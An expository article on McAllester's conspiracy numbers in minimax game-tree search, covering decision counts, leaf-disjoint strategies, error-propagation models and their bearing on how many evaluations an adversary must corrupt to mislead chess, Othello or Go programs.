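# Conspiracy Numbers as a Measure of How Many Evaluations an Adversary Must Corrupt

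## Game-tree search, evaluators and the conspiracy number

A program that plays a game such as chess, Othello or Go judges its moves by estimating the values of many possible future positions and combining the estimates into one figure. The conspiracy number, which the program can compute as it looks ahead, is the smallest number of those estimates that would have to change to bring the combined figure to some other value. The computer scientist David McAllester introduced it in the 1980s to measure how far a program can rely on an unfinished calculation.

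The conspiracy number also seems to bear on how well a program would withstand a hostile opponent. If a program would keep its chosen move unless a dozen evaluations were wrong at once, an opponent trying to trick it into a blunder would appear to need a dozen errors, while one would be enough against a less robust search. How far this is true depends on how the errors arise, and most of the evidence on this comes from chess and Go programs.

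### Looking ahead in a game

*Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms* (2025) defines a game tree as a graph in which each node corresponds to a position in a two-player game and each edge to a legal move. The root is the current position, where the program has to choose. Below it the program's moves and the opponent's moves alternate. (Strictly the branches can rejoin, because two orders of play may lead to the same position, but the word "tree" has stuck.)

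A computer can follow every branch of tic-tac-toe to the end of the game, but it cannot do this in chess or Go because the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of moves searched. The program therefore has to stop somewhere, and the positions where it stops are called leaves. A few leaves may be finished games with a known result. For the others, the program uses a function called the evaluator to estimate who stands better and by how much.

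Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces this pairing of search and evaluator to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The same pairing drove Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. An evaluator can be very simple. Vu, Ishitobi and colleagues (2016), in *Using Conspiracy Numbers for Improving Move Selection in Minimax Game-Tree Search*, wrote one for Othello that fits on a line:

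1000 × corners + 100 × mobility − 200 × discs next to an open corner − 100 × frontier discs + 1 × discs

Each term is the difference between the two players' values. Mobility is the number of available moves, and a frontier disc is one beside an empty square. The researchers tuned the weights by hand.

Given a value for every leaf, the program works back up the tree by the rule known as minimax. At its own turns it takes the maximum of the values below, because it will pick the best move for itself. At the opponent's turns it takes the minimum, because the opponent will do the reverse. A tree small enough to do in one's head appears on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Conspiracy Numbers* page, which credits it to the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer. The program has two moves, left and right, and the opponent has two replies to each. The leaves after the left move have the values 5 and 2,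 and the leaves after the right move have the values 3 and 4, with higher numbers better for the program. So the root value is

max(min(5, 2), min(3, 4)) = max(2, 3) = 3

and the program plays right. The 5 on the left looks tempting, but the opponent would never allow it.

### Learned evaluators and Monte Carlo tree search

Newer programs learn their evaluator. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and KataGo, an open-source Go program, both use a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a value and a set of move probabilities. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) writes this as (**p**, *v*) = *f*θ(*s*), where *s* is the position and θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The value *v* estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The vector **p** gives a probability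 to each next move, and so suggests which moves are worth examining. Researchers call the part of the network that produces *v* the value head and the part that produces **p** the policy head.

AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions without hand-written rules for what makes one good. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), its network starts with random weights and the system plays games against itself, while training adjusts the weights so that the network's two outputs better match the moves played and the results. KataGo is trained in much the same way, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes its policy head as competitive with top professionals even without search. In both programs, a single network evaluates every unfinished leaf.

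These programs use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead of plain minimax. MCTS grows the tree one leaf at a time through what *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) calls repeated playouts. Each playout starts at the root and walks down the tree, favouring moves with good results so far, a high probability from the policy head, or few visits. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds it as a new leaf, evaluates it with the network, and credits the value to every move on the path back to the root. In the notation of *Solving NP-Hard Problems on Graphs with Extended AlphaGo Zero* (2019), each move has a visit count *N*, a total value *W* and a mean value *Q* = *W*/*N*. When time runs out, the program plays the root move with the most visits.

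Averaging limits how far one bad estimate can shift a move's value. If a move has 99 visits and a mean value of 0.20, and the next leaf is evaluated at −1, a certain loss, the mean drops only to 0.188. Under minimax, that one leaf could lower the move's value to −1 if it were in the wrong place. But averaging can also hide a strong reply. In the small tree, an even average gives both moves 3.5, although the opponent can force a 2 on the left. MCTS reduces this error by mostly following the replies that look best for the opponent at the opponent's turns, so with enough visits the averages lean towards the minimax value. In a program of this kind, a move's visit count is roughly the number of leaf evaluations behind its value. The conspiracy number, however, is defined for minimax trees.

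### Counting conspirators

The conspiracy number of a value is the smallest number of leaves whose estimates must change for the root to take that value. The leaves in such a smallest set are the conspirators. The name is a metaphor, and nothing in it requires that the leaves influence one another. For the small tree above the counts match the table in Vu and colleagues:

| Root value | Conspiracy number | Leaves that must change |
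|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | the 5 or the 2, and also the 3 or the 4 |
| 2 | 1 | the 3 or the 4 |
| 3 | 0 | none, since 3 is the present value |
| 4 | 1 | the 2 or the 3 |
| 5 | 1 | the 2 |
| 6 | 2 | the 5 and the 2, or the 3 and the 4 |

Lowering one leaf on the right to 2 is enough to bring the root down to 2, because the opponent will then choose that leaf and the program can do no better than 2 on either side. Bringing the root down to 1 takes two leaves, one on each side, because if only the right move drops to 1, the program can play left and still get 2. Raising the root to 6 also takes two leaves, but both must be replies to the same move, because the opponent would otherwise choose the reply that was not raised.

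The conspiracy number never falls as the target moves further from the current root value. A leaf where the game has finished can never join a conspiracy, because its value is a fixed result rather than an estimate. McAllester's recursion computes the number from the leaves upward, using the same reasoning about which player can escape to another move.

The root value can change without changing the move. If the 3 becomes a 4, the root value rises to 4, but the program still plays right. If the 2 becomes a 4 instead, the root value also rises to 4, but the program plays left. An opponent gains from a wrong score only if it leads to a bad move, so the more useful measure is often the decision count, which is the smallest number of leaf values that must change for the program to choose a different move.

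In the small tree the decision count is 1, and choosing different unfinished leaves at that depth could not raise it. The program would switch to another move if the value of just one reply to its chosen move dropped far enough. A higher count requires a deeper tree, in which the program has a second good answer to each of the opponent's replies.

### What McAllester wanted to measure

The idea first appeared in 1985 in an MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory technical report, which the Chessprogramming wiki's *David McAllester* page lists as *A New Procedure for Growing Minimax Trees*. In a large game, a program must base its decisions on an incomplete tree. McAllester's 1988 journal article, *Conspiracy numbers for min-max search*, proposes the conspiracy number as a new measure of how accurate such a tree's root value is. The root value looks more reliable if shifting it by a given amount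 takes ten altered leaves rather than one.

McAllester wanted a rule for where to search next, and his rule was to grow the tree so that a change in the root value would require as large a conspiracy as possible. Vu and colleagues explain the resulting algorithm, conspiracy number search, with two settings. The first is a threshold, and the search treats any value with a conspiracy number above it as unlikely. The second is the width of the range of values that the search may leave open. With the threshold at 1, the small tree leaves everything from 2 to 5 open. To rule out 2, the search expands the leaves that could change the root value to 2, which are the 3 and the 4. Suppose it expands the 3 and finds two continuations for the program there. That position can now fall to 2 only if both continuations fall, so the conspiracy through it has grown from one leaf to two. The search then does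 the same to the 4 and continues until the range is narrow enough.

Vu and colleagues write that conspiracy-number search had little success as a way to play games and that later studies exposed its drawbacks. McAllester returned to the idea with Deniz Yuret in 1993, in a method that needs less computation. It tracks only the number of leaves that must change to lower the root value by a fixed margin and the number that must change to raise it by the same margin. Proof-number search, a descendant that determines only whether a position is won or lost, did very well at solving games.

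All of this work on the conspiracy number assumes that leaf evaluations might be wrong because the search has not gone deep enough, and that more search will correct them. It does not consider an adversary who tries to make them wrong.

### From accuracy to robustness

An adversary in a board game makes every second move, which gives it some influence over which positions the program has to evaluate. It cannot change the program's estimates directly, so corrupting an evaluation here means bringing about a position that the evaluator gets wrong.

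Some evaluation errors are scattered, a little too high in one position and a little too low in another. Others come from a blind spot, a class of positions that the evaluator systematically misjudges. The Othello formula quoted earlier has a fairly obvious one. Apart from corners, it gives no credit for discs that the opponent can never flip, so it tends to undervalue positions decided by a long row of such discs along the edge. A neural network has no list of terms to check for omissions, and people usually discover its blind spots when somebody exploits them.

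One way to exploit it is to train an adversarial policy, an opponent that learns to beat one particular program and need not play well in general. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes such opponents in simulated physical contests such as sumo wrestling. The adversary earned a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. In two of the games it learned never to stand up, and it won by positioning its body so that the victim's observations led to poor actions. Most victims coped well with strange observations that nobody had optimised against them, so unfamiliarity alone did not explain the collapse.

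The same narrowness shows up in Go, where *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* attacked KataGo. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) reports that the Go adversaries play badly against ordinary enthusiasts, and attributes the weakness they exploit to self-play, which cannot guarantee an unexploitable strategy in finite training.

A high conspiracy number looks reassuring against an adversary like this. One well-chosen position is enough to defeat a program whose choice depends on a single estimate. If the choice would change only when ten estimates were wrong together, the adversary appears to need ten such positions in the same search, and might not manage that even if it can manage one.

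Inferring a hard task from a large count assumes that the errors are independent, so that a mistake at one leaf does not make a mistake at another more likely. The count is computed from the shape of the tree and the values at its leaves, and it does not measure whether those values tend to be wrong together.

There are three views of the conspiracy number, and they differ over how much the cause of evaluation errors matters. The first is that the number is a guarantee whatever the cause, because fewer wrong evaluations than that cannot change the program's choice from the right move to a wrong one. The second is that the number determines how likely failure is. If errors at the leaves are independent, as *Error analysis in minimax trees* models them, a wrong move becomes less likely with each further error it requires. The third is that the number gives little assurance when one network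 evaluates every leaf, since a single flaw in that network could corrupt as many evaluations as the adversary needs.

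## First view: a wrong move needs at least as many wrong evaluations as the count

The argument that the count is a guarantee relies only on how minimax combines leaf values. The program can compute the count before it moves.

### The count at a threshold

Choose a threshold *t* that the root value meets, so that the program rates its position at *t* or better. To find how many leaves would have to fall below *t* before the root value did, give every node of the tree a number, starting from the leaves:

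- A leaf worth at least *t* has the number 1, because lowering that one leaf is enough. A leaf already below *t* has the number 0.
- At a maximising node, where the program moves, add up the numbers of the children. The program can escape to any child that still meets *t*, so all of them have to fall.
- At a minimising node, where the opponent moves, take the smallest number among the children. The opponent needs only one reply that falls below *t*, and the cheapest one will do.

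These rules give 0 to any node already below *t*. A leaf where the game has ended with a result of at least *t* gets an infinite number, since that result can't be lowered. Vu and colleagues write out the same recursion for each possible root value. When the aim is to raise the root value instead of lowering it, the two operations swap, so the rule takes the minimum at the program's turns and the sum at the opponent's.

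In this example, a program has to choose between two moves, A and B. It scores positions from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If it plays A, the opponent can reply with A1 or A2, and then the program moves again. After A1 it has three moves, which lead to leaves worth 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. After A2 it has two, which lead to leaves worth 0.7 and 0.65. If it plays B, the opponent has three replies, and the search stops after each one, at leaves worth 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7.

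A = min(max(0.7, 0.6, 0.8), max(0.7, 0.65)) = min(0.8, 0.7) = 0.7

B = min(0.4, 0.3, 0.7) = 0.3

So the program plays A. All five leaves under A meet the threshold of 0.5. A1 has number 3 and A2 has number 2, and A takes the smaller. B already fails the threshold and adds 0, so the root's number is 2.

The number depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.7 it drops to 1, because only one of the leaves after A2 is worth that much, and lowering that leaf brings the root value down to 0.65. At 0.3 it rises to 3, because B also meets that threshold, so an adversary must corrupt one leaf under B as well as both leaves after A2 to bring the root value below 0.3.

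### Strategies that share no leaf

The same number has a second meaning that explains why the first view treats it as a kind of redundancy. A strategy for the program is a subtree containing one move at each of the program's turns and every reply by the opponent. If every leaf is worth at least *t*, the strategy proves that the root is too, because the program can follow it whatever the opponent does.

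One strategy in the tree above plays A, then answers A1 with the move rated 0.8 and A2 with the move rated 0.7. Another plays A, then answers A1 with the move rated 0.7 and A2 with the move rated 0.65. Both prove that the root is worth at least 0.5, and they share no leaf. No third strategy is disjoint from both, because it would have to answer A2, where the program has only two moves. The largest number of leaf-disjoint strategies is therefore 2, the same number the recursion gave.

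The two numbers agree in every tree, and the proof only has to show that they obey the same rules.

A leaf worth at least *t* has one strategy, and a leaf below *t* has none. At a maximising node, each strategy picks a single child. Strategies that go through different children cannot share a leaf, so the largest number of leaf-disjoint strategies at the node is the sum of the largest numbers at its children. At a minimising node, a strategy must deal with every reply, so it contains one smaller strategy under each child. Having *k* leaf-disjoint strategies at the node therefore requires *k* of them under every child, so the largest number at the node is at most the minimum over its children. The node always achieves this minimum, because joining the first strategy under each child gives one strategy, joining the second under each child gives another, and so on. The largest number of leaf-disjoint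 strategies and the count are equal at the leaves and follow the same rules upward, so they are equal at the root.

Breaking a bound takes at least as many corrupted leaves as there are disjoint strategies, because each strategy must contain a corrupted leaf and no leaf belongs to two of them. The equality also shows that some set of exactly that many leaves is always enough. The number is therefore the best possible lower bound on how many leaves must be corrupted, for anyone who knows only the tree and its values.

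A network of water pipes behaves in the same way. Each leaf that meets the threshold is a pipe that carries one litre a second, and every other leaf is a blocked pipe. The program's options are connected in parallel, so their flows add up. The opponent's replies are connected in series, so the reply with the smallest flow limits the flow through all of them. The total flow equals both the number of separate routes through the network and the smallest number of pipes that must be cut to stop it. Each route is a strategy, and the pipes in the smallest cut are the conspirators.

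### The decision count and the guarantee

A fall in the root value does not always change the move, so the guarantee has to be about the decision count. In the tree above, the program switches from A to B when B meets some threshold that A does not, assuming it stays with A in a tie. The decision count is the smallest total, over all thresholds, of the number of leaves needed to bring A below the threshold plus the number needed to bring B up to it.

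| Threshold | Leaves to bring A below it | Leaves to bring B up to it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The decision count is 2, and the two leaves after A2 are the only pair of conspirators that works. For example, raising the leaves worth 0.4 and 0.3 under B brings B only to 0.7, level with A, because B's third reply is still worth 0.7. When there are more than two moves to choose from, the decision count is the smallest result of this calculation across all the alternatives.

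If the program's choice is wrong, some other move is better. Correcting every wrong leaf value would then change the choice, because minimax ranks the moves correctly when every leaf has its true value. The decision count is the smallest number of changed leaves that can change the choice, so at least that many leaf values must be wrong. If the program plays A in the example and A is a mistake, at least two of the eight leaf values are wrong.

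This argument holds whatever causes the errors. They can be random, arranged by an adversary, or all due to one flaw, and they need not be independent. An adversary who can cause only one misjudged leaf in this search cannot make the program choose A wrongly.

In principle every chess position is won, drawn or lost, so an estimate of 0.7 is never exactly right, and in that sense every leaf in the example is already wrong. The proof still holds if "true value" refers to any better set of estimates, such as those from a much deeper search, and "wrong" means different from those estimates. It also allows for small errors. If fewer leaves than the decision count are off by more than some amount *d*, the program still prefers its chosen move after those leaves are corrected. The remaining errors, each no larger than *d*, can shift the value of any move by at most *d*, because taking a maximum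 or a minimum never magnifies an error. The chosen move is therefore at most 2*d* worse than the best one. For example, if small errors run up to 0.05, a search with a decision count of 2 and only one badly misjudged leaf chooses a move at most 0.1 worse than the best one.

The guarantee also means that a wrong choice resting on *k* wrong leaves has a decision count of at most *k*. Suppose that both leaves after A2 are really worth 0.2, so that A is worth 0.2 and B, at 0.3, is the right move. If the evaluator overrates just one of those leaves at 0.7, the program will play A. The decision count is then 1, because correcting that leaf would change the move back to B. A program could therefore keep searching when the count is low. If the count stays high, the program's choice can be wrong only if at least that many leaf evaluations are wrong.

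The phrase "at least that numerous" is the weak point, because a large search will misjudge some of the many positions it evaluates. If a program looks at a million leaves and misjudges one in a thousand, it has a thousand wrong leaves, so a decision count of fifty does not rule out a wrong move. The guarantee still restricts where the errors must be, since a false bound can stand at the root only if every strategy that proves it contains at least one overrated leaf. A thousand errors scattered across the tree may miss most of those strategies, while fifty in the right places would affect all of them. The guarantee does not give the probability that errors fall in those places.

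*Critical Position Identification in Games and Its Application to Speculative Play* (Khalid, Yusof and colleagues, 2015) describes McAllester's search as probabilistic and states that when it stops, it assures only the most likely answer, not a correct one. This is consistent with the guarantee, which ensures a correct move only if fewer evaluations are wrong than the count. The guarantee does not limit how many evaluations are actually wrong.

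### Growing a tree until the count is high

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Conspiracy Number Search* page, each round of McAllester's procedure has four phases, in which the program selects a leaf, expands it, evaluates the result and backs it up to the root. The method differs from others in how it selects the leaf. According to Vu and colleagues, the program looks at the highest and lowest root values it still considers possible, picks whichever of the two already needs more conspirators, and expands one of those conspirators.

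In the example, suppose the program treats any root value that needs more than one conspirator as unlikely, and stops when the remaining range is no wider than 0.1. At first the range runs from 0.65 to 0.8. The root value falls to 0.65 if the better leaf after A2 drops, and no single change takes it lower. It rises to 0.8 if either leaf after A2 goes up that far, and it can go higher only with a change after A1 as well. Both ends of the range need one conspirator, so the program may start with either.

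If the program tries to rule out 0.8, it has to expand both leaves after A2, because either could produce that value. The opponent is to move in both positions. Suppose the leaf worth 0.7 has two replies, worth 0.75 and 0.7, and the leaf worth 0.65 has two replies, worth 0.65 and 0.7. Each position keeps its old value, but it can now reach 0.8 only if both of its replies rise. That takes two conspirators, so the program drops 0.8 from the range. A single change can now produce at most 0.75, so the range is 0.65 to 0.75 and the search stops.

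The lower end has not moved because, after one more level of search with the opponent to move, the opponent still needs only one reply to turn out better than expected. The program's turns protect against a fall, because a second good move there adds to the sum. Vu and colleagues point out this asymmetry and use only even search depths in their method, so that the numbers on the two sides of the root value are comparable.

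The decision count is also still 2, since one bad reply in each of the two expanded positions would ruin A2. To raise it, the program would have to look one level further and find second answers for itself. If it had two adequate moves after each of the four new replies, ruining A2 would take four wrong leaves. A1, which takes three, would then be the weakest part of A, and the decision count would be 3. This would take 12 new evaluations, four at the first extra level and eight at the second, in a game where every player has only two moves. Chess would require far more.

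The summary of McAllester's *Conspiracy numbers for min-max search* describes the procedure as a heuristic that gradually rules out bad moves near the root, which should concentrate the search on better ones. The resulting trees are narrow, often with a few very deep lines, and the program has to keep the whole tree in memory to know which leaf to expand next.

The procedure is designed to find a stable root value, but the choice of move can still be fragile when that value is stable, as in the example. Ulf Lorenz and his colleagues later targeted the decision count directly, calling it an extended conspiracy number, and built chess programs around it.

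### The practical record

Vu and colleagues list studies that exposed drawbacks in McAllester's procedure, including Schaeffer's *Conspiracy Numbers* (1990), Klingbeil and Schaeffer's *Empirical Results with Conspiracy Numbers* (1990), and Lister and Schaeffer's *An Analysis of the Conspiracy Numbers Algorithm* (1994). They say the method received little attention despite the improvements such studies proposed. Khalid and colleagues cite much the same literature and refer to "discouraging results".

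The drawbacks are mostly computational. A node needs a conspiracy number for every value that the root could take. This is easy when an evaluator has six possible outputs, as in the small table that usually illustrates the idea, but a chess program that scores positions in hundredths of a pawn, from ten pawns down to ten pawns up, has 2,001. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, good positional play requires such fine-grained scores, but they made the search inefficient and unstable. Early versions also had to finish each line with a quiescence search, which plays out captures and similar moves until the position is calm enough to evaluate. Most programs reduce this work by giving the quiescence search bounds on which scores could still matter, but conspiracy-number search had no such bounds to pass on.

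Keeping the tree in memory also slowed the search. *Parallel Game-Tree Search with Conspiracy Numbers* tested the strength of four ways of sharing the work among processors in a chess program. Evaluating a position's successors in parallel on ten processors gave a speedup of only 4.5, because the search spent so much time traversing the stored tree. Letting all the processors search the stored tree at once gave 4.6, because the trees were so narrow that the processors interfered with one another when they updated the nodes. A combination of two other schemes did best, at 6.3.

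Some findings were more favorable. In 1990 van der Meulen compared the published versions of the algorithm, proposed three improvements, and reported experiments suggesting that SSS*, another best-first search, was a weak version of conspiracy-number search. *Parallel Game-Tree Search with Conspiracy Numbers* reached a similar conclusion. Both described SSS* as superior to alpha-beta, the standard method, which searches one line at a time and skips branches that cannot affect the result. If they were right, McAllester's procedure included a strong algorithm as a special case. Strong chess programs of the time still used depth-first methods like alpha-beta, and the wiki lists only three chess programs that used conspiracy-number search or one of its refinements.

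The idea fared better where positions have few possible values. Elkan (1989), in *Conspiracy Numbers and Caching for Searching And/Or Trees and Theorem-Proving*, applied it to automated proof. A theorem prover can establish a goal by any one of several rules, and each rule may require it to establish several smaller goals. The choice of rule corresponds to the maximising player's move, and the list of smaller goals corresponds to the opponent's options. Each goal is either provable or not. Elkan's experiments indicated that conspiracy numbers were effective, and that the prover's new way of storing earlier results was especially so. Khalid and colleagues place this paper among the discouraging ones, which seems harsh for the half on theorem proving. Proof-number search succeeds at solving games for much the same reason. It needs only the rules and no evaluator, but this also means it cannot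 choose a move in an opening or a middle game, where the end is too far away for the search to reach.

These results are evidence against using the procedure to decide where to search. They do not affect the guarantee, since the recursion also works on trees grown by other methods. Most of the experiments do suggest that a program would need a lot of computation to keep its count high everywhere.

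Vu and colleagues argued instead that the earlier methods failed because they looked at one or two conspiracy numbers at a time, which is too little information to act on. Their method uses all of them. It weights each possible root value by one divided by its conspiracy number, so that values that are hard to reach count for little, and picks moves by the weighted average instead of the minimax value. They tested it in Othello against plain alpha-beta, with 40 games for each pairing and both players looking five moves ahead. With the evaluation formula quoted in the previous section, the new method lost by 19 points to 21. With a cruder formula, which dropped the terms for frontier discs and for discs next to an open corner, it won by 28 to 12.

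The cruder result is suggestive, and the researchers expected the method to help weak evaluators more than strong ones. But 40 games is a small sample, and games between players with different formulas showed no clear order. The players also searched to equal depth rather than for equal time. The weighted method has to build a full minimax tree, which the researchers call its most notable drawback, so an alpha-beta program given the same time could have searched deeper.

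### Alpha-beta-conspiracy search

In 1993, McAllester and Yuret devised alpha-beta-conspiracy search, a method that uses fewer computing resources. The *ICGA Journal* republished their internal report on it as McAllester and Yuret (2002) because specialists cited it often but few others knew of it.

McAllester and Yuret describe alpha-beta as a search for two strategies. The program's strategy establishes a lower bound on the root value, the opponent's establishes an upper bound, and together they fix the value. Programmers had long known that forced moves deserve deeper search. McAllester and Yuret observed that only a side's own forced moves matter in that side's strategy.

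The number of evaluations that must be wrong for the program's lower bound to fail grows only at the program's turns, where the recursion adds a term for each good move. If the program has only one good move, that move is forced, the sum has a single term, and the number doesn't grow. The line after a forced move is therefore no better protected than before and needs more search. Whether the opponent's replies are forced doesn't affect this number, because the recursion takes the minimum over the replies however many there are. For the upper bound, the roles are reversed.

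Alpha-beta-conspiracy search gives each node two depths where ordinary alpha-beta has one, so that a run of forced moves by the program deepens the search only in the program's strategy. A move counts as forced when the alternatives are worse by a set margin. The Chessprogramming wiki calls this the singular margin, after singular extensions, an earlier technique that deepens the search wherever one move is far better than the rest. McAllester and Yuret derive the scheme from the theory of conspiracy numbers and justify its structure with two theorems that connect the scheme to the theory.

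Alpha-beta-conspiracy search is attractive under the first view because it lets a program add protection exactly where a bound rests on a single line, without storing a large tree or a separate number for every possible score. There is little evidence about how well it plays. Vu and colleagues know of little analysis or application of it. They also write that neither of McAllester's algorithms was very successful, but the paper they cite for this appeared in 1990, three years before alpha-beta-conspiracy search existed.

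### The count belongs to one finished tree

The decision count describes the tree as it stands when the search stops. A count of 2 means that changing any one evaluation in that tree would not change the move. It does not guarantee that the program would have played the same move if one evaluation had come out differently during the search, because a different value at one leaf can change which positions the program searches next. The tree would usually change, and the program would then compare its moves using leaves that the first tree did not contain.

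The guarantee still holds, because it applies to the tree the program has when it chooses a move. But the count is no longer a fixed property of the position. An adversary has some influence over it, since an early wrong evaluation may steer the search towards a tree in which only a few errors are enough to cause a wrong move.

More search can lower the count as well as raise it. If the program expands the better leaf after A2 and finds that the position is worth 0.2, then A2 takes its value from its other leaf, worth 0.65. The program still prefers A, but its decision count has gone from 2 to 1. The earlier count depended on a wrong evaluation, which the extra search corrected. Khalid and colleagues recorded conspiracy numbers in tic-tac-toe at several search depths. For the first move of the game, the smallest number they recorded was 1 at a depth of two moves, 6 at three, 4 at four and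 13 at five.

A count taken from a pruned tree can be too low. In the example, alpha-beta first finds that A is worth 0.7. It then searches B, finds that the opponent's first reply leads to 0.4, and skips the other two replies because B is already worse than A. Applying the recursion to the remaining tree gives a decision count of 1, since raising that single leaf above 0.7 would make B look better. But if the leaf had been worth more than 0.7, the program would have gone on to the second reply, found 0.3, and stayed with A. The low count errs on the side of caution, but getting the full count would require evaluating the branches that alpha-beta is designed to skip.

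### Positions that two move orders reach

The recursion also counts some positions more than once. Suppose the program has two good moves, *x* and *y*. It plays one, the opponent gives the same reply either way, and the program then plays the other. Both lines end in the same position, but they have separate leaves in the tree, so the recursion adds 1 and 1 and gets 2. Yet one wrong evaluation of that position makes both leaves wrong.

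*On Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Deterministic Games* explains that theorists usually avoid the problem of transpositions by treating the whole history of the game as part of the position. Two lines that reach the same board then end in different positions, and the graph becomes a tree. This is harmless for analysing a search algorithm, but it overstates the number of mistakes an adversary needs, because an evaluator that looks only at the board will give both copies the same value. The guarantee still holds for leaves, but a decision count of 2 may correspond to a single misjudged position.

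Removing the duplicates is hard because the recursion works only if the branches share no positions. Suppose the program has three moves, each with two replies, and the six leaves are copies of only three positions, P, Q and R. The first move leads to P or Q, the second to Q or R, and the third to P or R. All three positions meet the threshold. The recursion gives each move the number 1 and adds these to get 3. But overrating just two positions, P and Q, would spoil all three moves, while overrating only one would leave one move sound.

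The equality with disjoint strategies also fails. Each strategy here is a single move with its two replies, and any two of these pairs share a position, so no two strategies are disjoint. Counting disjoint strategies gives 1 and the recursion gives 3, but the right answer is 2.

When there are many moves with two replies each, finding the smallest set of positions that spoils every move is the same as the vertex cover problem in graph theory, which asks for the fewest points that touch every line in a network. No known algorithm solves it quickly for all large networks. Counting strategies that share no position still gives a safe lower bound, because spoiling each one takes a separate misjudged position. As in the schematic case, though, that bound can be smaller than the number of misjudged positions an adversary would need.

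## Second view: with independent errors, the count sets how fast failure becomes unlikely

The guarantee does not show how often an evaluator makes enough mistakes in the right places. Estimating this requires an assumption about how mistakes arise. Ulf Lorenz and Burkhard Monien of the University of Paderborn chose a simple one in *Error analysis in minimax trees* (2004), which began as a conference paper in 2002. Their evaluator gives the right value at each leaf with a fixed probability, independently of the other leaves.

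### The error at the root

In the model, each leaf is either good or bad for the program. The same reasoning works for any threshold *t* if a good leaf is one whose true value is at least *t* and a mistake is an estimate on the wrong side of *t*. Let *e* be the chance of a mistake at a leaf. Lorenz and Monien proved that searching is useful if and only if at least two leaf-disjoint strategies prove the root value. They also proved that with *k* such strategies, the chance of a wrong root value shrinks in proportion to *e*^*k* as *e* becomes small.

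In the worked tree, suppose all five leaves under A are truly worth at least 0.5 and the evaluator misjudges each with probability 0.05. The program has three good answers to A1, so that reply looks bad only if all three are misjudged, which has probability 0.05³ = 0.000125. It has two good answers to A2, which gives 0.05² = 0.0025. A falls below the threshold if either reply looks bad:

1 − (1 − 0.000125)(1 − 0.0025) ≈ 0.0026

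So the program wrongly rejects A about one time in 380. If it had evaluated A without searching, it would have been wrong one time in 20.

For any error chance *e*, the formula is *e*² + *e*³ − *e*⁵, and when *e* is small almost all of it comes from *e*². The table compares A with a position where the opponent also has two replies but the program has only one good answer to each.

| Error chance per leaf | One good answer to each reply | Move A |
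|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.011 |
| 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.0026 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.00010 |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0000010 |

Searching roughly doubles the error when there is only one good answer. When there are two, reducing the leaves' error rate tenfold reduces the error rate of the verdict on A about a hundredfold.

The exponent matches the count because both follow the same rules up the tree. At the program's turn, a good position looks bad only if every good move in it looks bad. Because the errors are independent, the chances of these misjudgments multiply, so their exponents of *e* add. At the opponent's turn, one misjudged reply is enough to make a good position look bad. The chances roughly add, and when *e* is small the term with the smallest exponent outweighs the others. The conspiracy recursion also adds at the program's turns and takes the minimum at the opponent's.

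The root value changes only if every leaf in some set fails together. A set of two leaves fails with probability of about *e*² and a set of three with about *e*³, so when errors are rare, the smallest sets that can change the root value account for nearly all the failures. The conspirators in these sets are therefore the most likely cause of a wrong result, and also the fewest leaves an adversary could corrupt to produce one.

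With twenty disjoint strategies, the chance of failure would be around 0.05²⁰, or 10⁻²⁶, if only one set of twenty leaves could cause it. More such sets would raise the chance. If the opponent had 30 replies and the program had exactly twenty good answers to each, failure would be 30 times more likely, which is still negligible. In deep trees, however, the number of smallest sets can grow as fast as the count, which matters for the objection from Beal, Nau and Pearl below.

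"Useful" has a strict meaning in the first theorem. In *Error Minimizing Minimax*, Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009) calculated the error after searching one move ahead in positions with two moves. If both moves win, the error is *e*². If one wins and one loses, it is *e*(1 − *e*), because the program errs only if it underrates the winning move and judges the losing one correctly. When *e* is 0.05, this error is 0.0475, slightly lower than from evaluating the position directly, although only one strategy proves the win. So a single strategy can help a little, but the root's error becomes negligible compared with a leaf's, as the leaves get more reliable, only when there are two or more strategies.

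### Estimates and true values

The theorem is about the number of strategies made of truly good leaves, but a program can count only leaves that look good. How much this matters depends on how common good positions are.

Suppose half of all leaves are good, independently of one another. An evaluator that errs 5% of the time is then wrong about 5% of the leaves it rates as good. If it rates all five leaves under A as good, the chance that A is really bad is again 0.0026. But suppose only one leaf in ten is good. Out of 1,000 leaves, the evaluator correctly rates 95 as good and wrongly rates another 45 as good, so about 32% of its favourable estimates are false. The chance that A is really bad is then 13%, although the evaluator, tree and count are unchanged.

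The count still helps here, because with ten good answers to a single reply, the chance that all ten are false is about 1 in 85,000. But this chance is the share of favourable estimates that are false, raised to the power of the count, and that share can be much higher than the evaluator's overall error rate. A program searching a bad position for a way out will often have this problem, since most of the lines it examines will be losing.

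### Dice and averages

Doerr and Lorenz (2006), in *Error Propagation in Game Trees*, extended the analysis beyond two-valued leaves and again found that the largest number of leaf-disjoint strategies describes how the quality of the root value depends on the quality of the leaf evaluations. Their proof relies on prime factorisation of polynomials, which suits the problem because the chance of a wrong root value is a polynomial in *e*.

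They then added positions where a die decides what happens next, as in backgammon. The program gives such a position the average of the values that follow the possible rolls. Many disjoint strategies still protect the root value, but a root value can now be robust without them.

Suppose a move leads to the roll of a six-sided die, each roll leads to a leaf truly worth 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. The player cannot choose the roll, so the only strategy contains all six leaves. Yet if the evaluator misjudges two leaves as worth 0, the average is still 0.53. It drops below 0.5 only if at least three leaves are misjudged this way. With an error chance of 0.05 per leaf, that happens with probability 0.0022, slightly less than the failure probability of move A, which has two disjoint strategies.

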